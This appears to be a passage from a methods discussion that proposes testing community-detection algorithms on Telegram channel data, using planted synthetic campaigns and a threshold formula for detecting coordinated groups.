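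TeleTwin's data could support a direct test. The researchers released the campaign labels and the identifiers of the real messages, so others can collect those messages again from Telegram. They withheld the campaign texts but offer, on request, the program that generated them. The test would give the planted channels links that no real channel shares, then links that ten or a hundred real channels share, and run both algorithms on each version.

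The experiment should measure how many planted channels are grouped in the same community and how many real channels are grouped with them. Showing that a community is unusually dense isn't enough, because *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* found significantly dense groups in nearly all the kinds of activity it examined in 26 labelled campaigns, even where those groups did not match the campaign. The experiment should also include a run with no planted campaign for comparison.

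Campaign size should vary too. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* derives how strong the evidence between members must be for an exhaustive search of all possible groups to detect a campaign. It measures the evidence for each pair on a scale where chance has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. For a campaign of k accounts among n, an average above

2√(ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

is enough in large networks. With 200 channels in total, the formula gives about 1.9 for a campaign of five, 1.2 for ten and 0.7 for 20. These are rough figures for a network this small, and practical algorithms can't check every group, so they may need stronger evidence.
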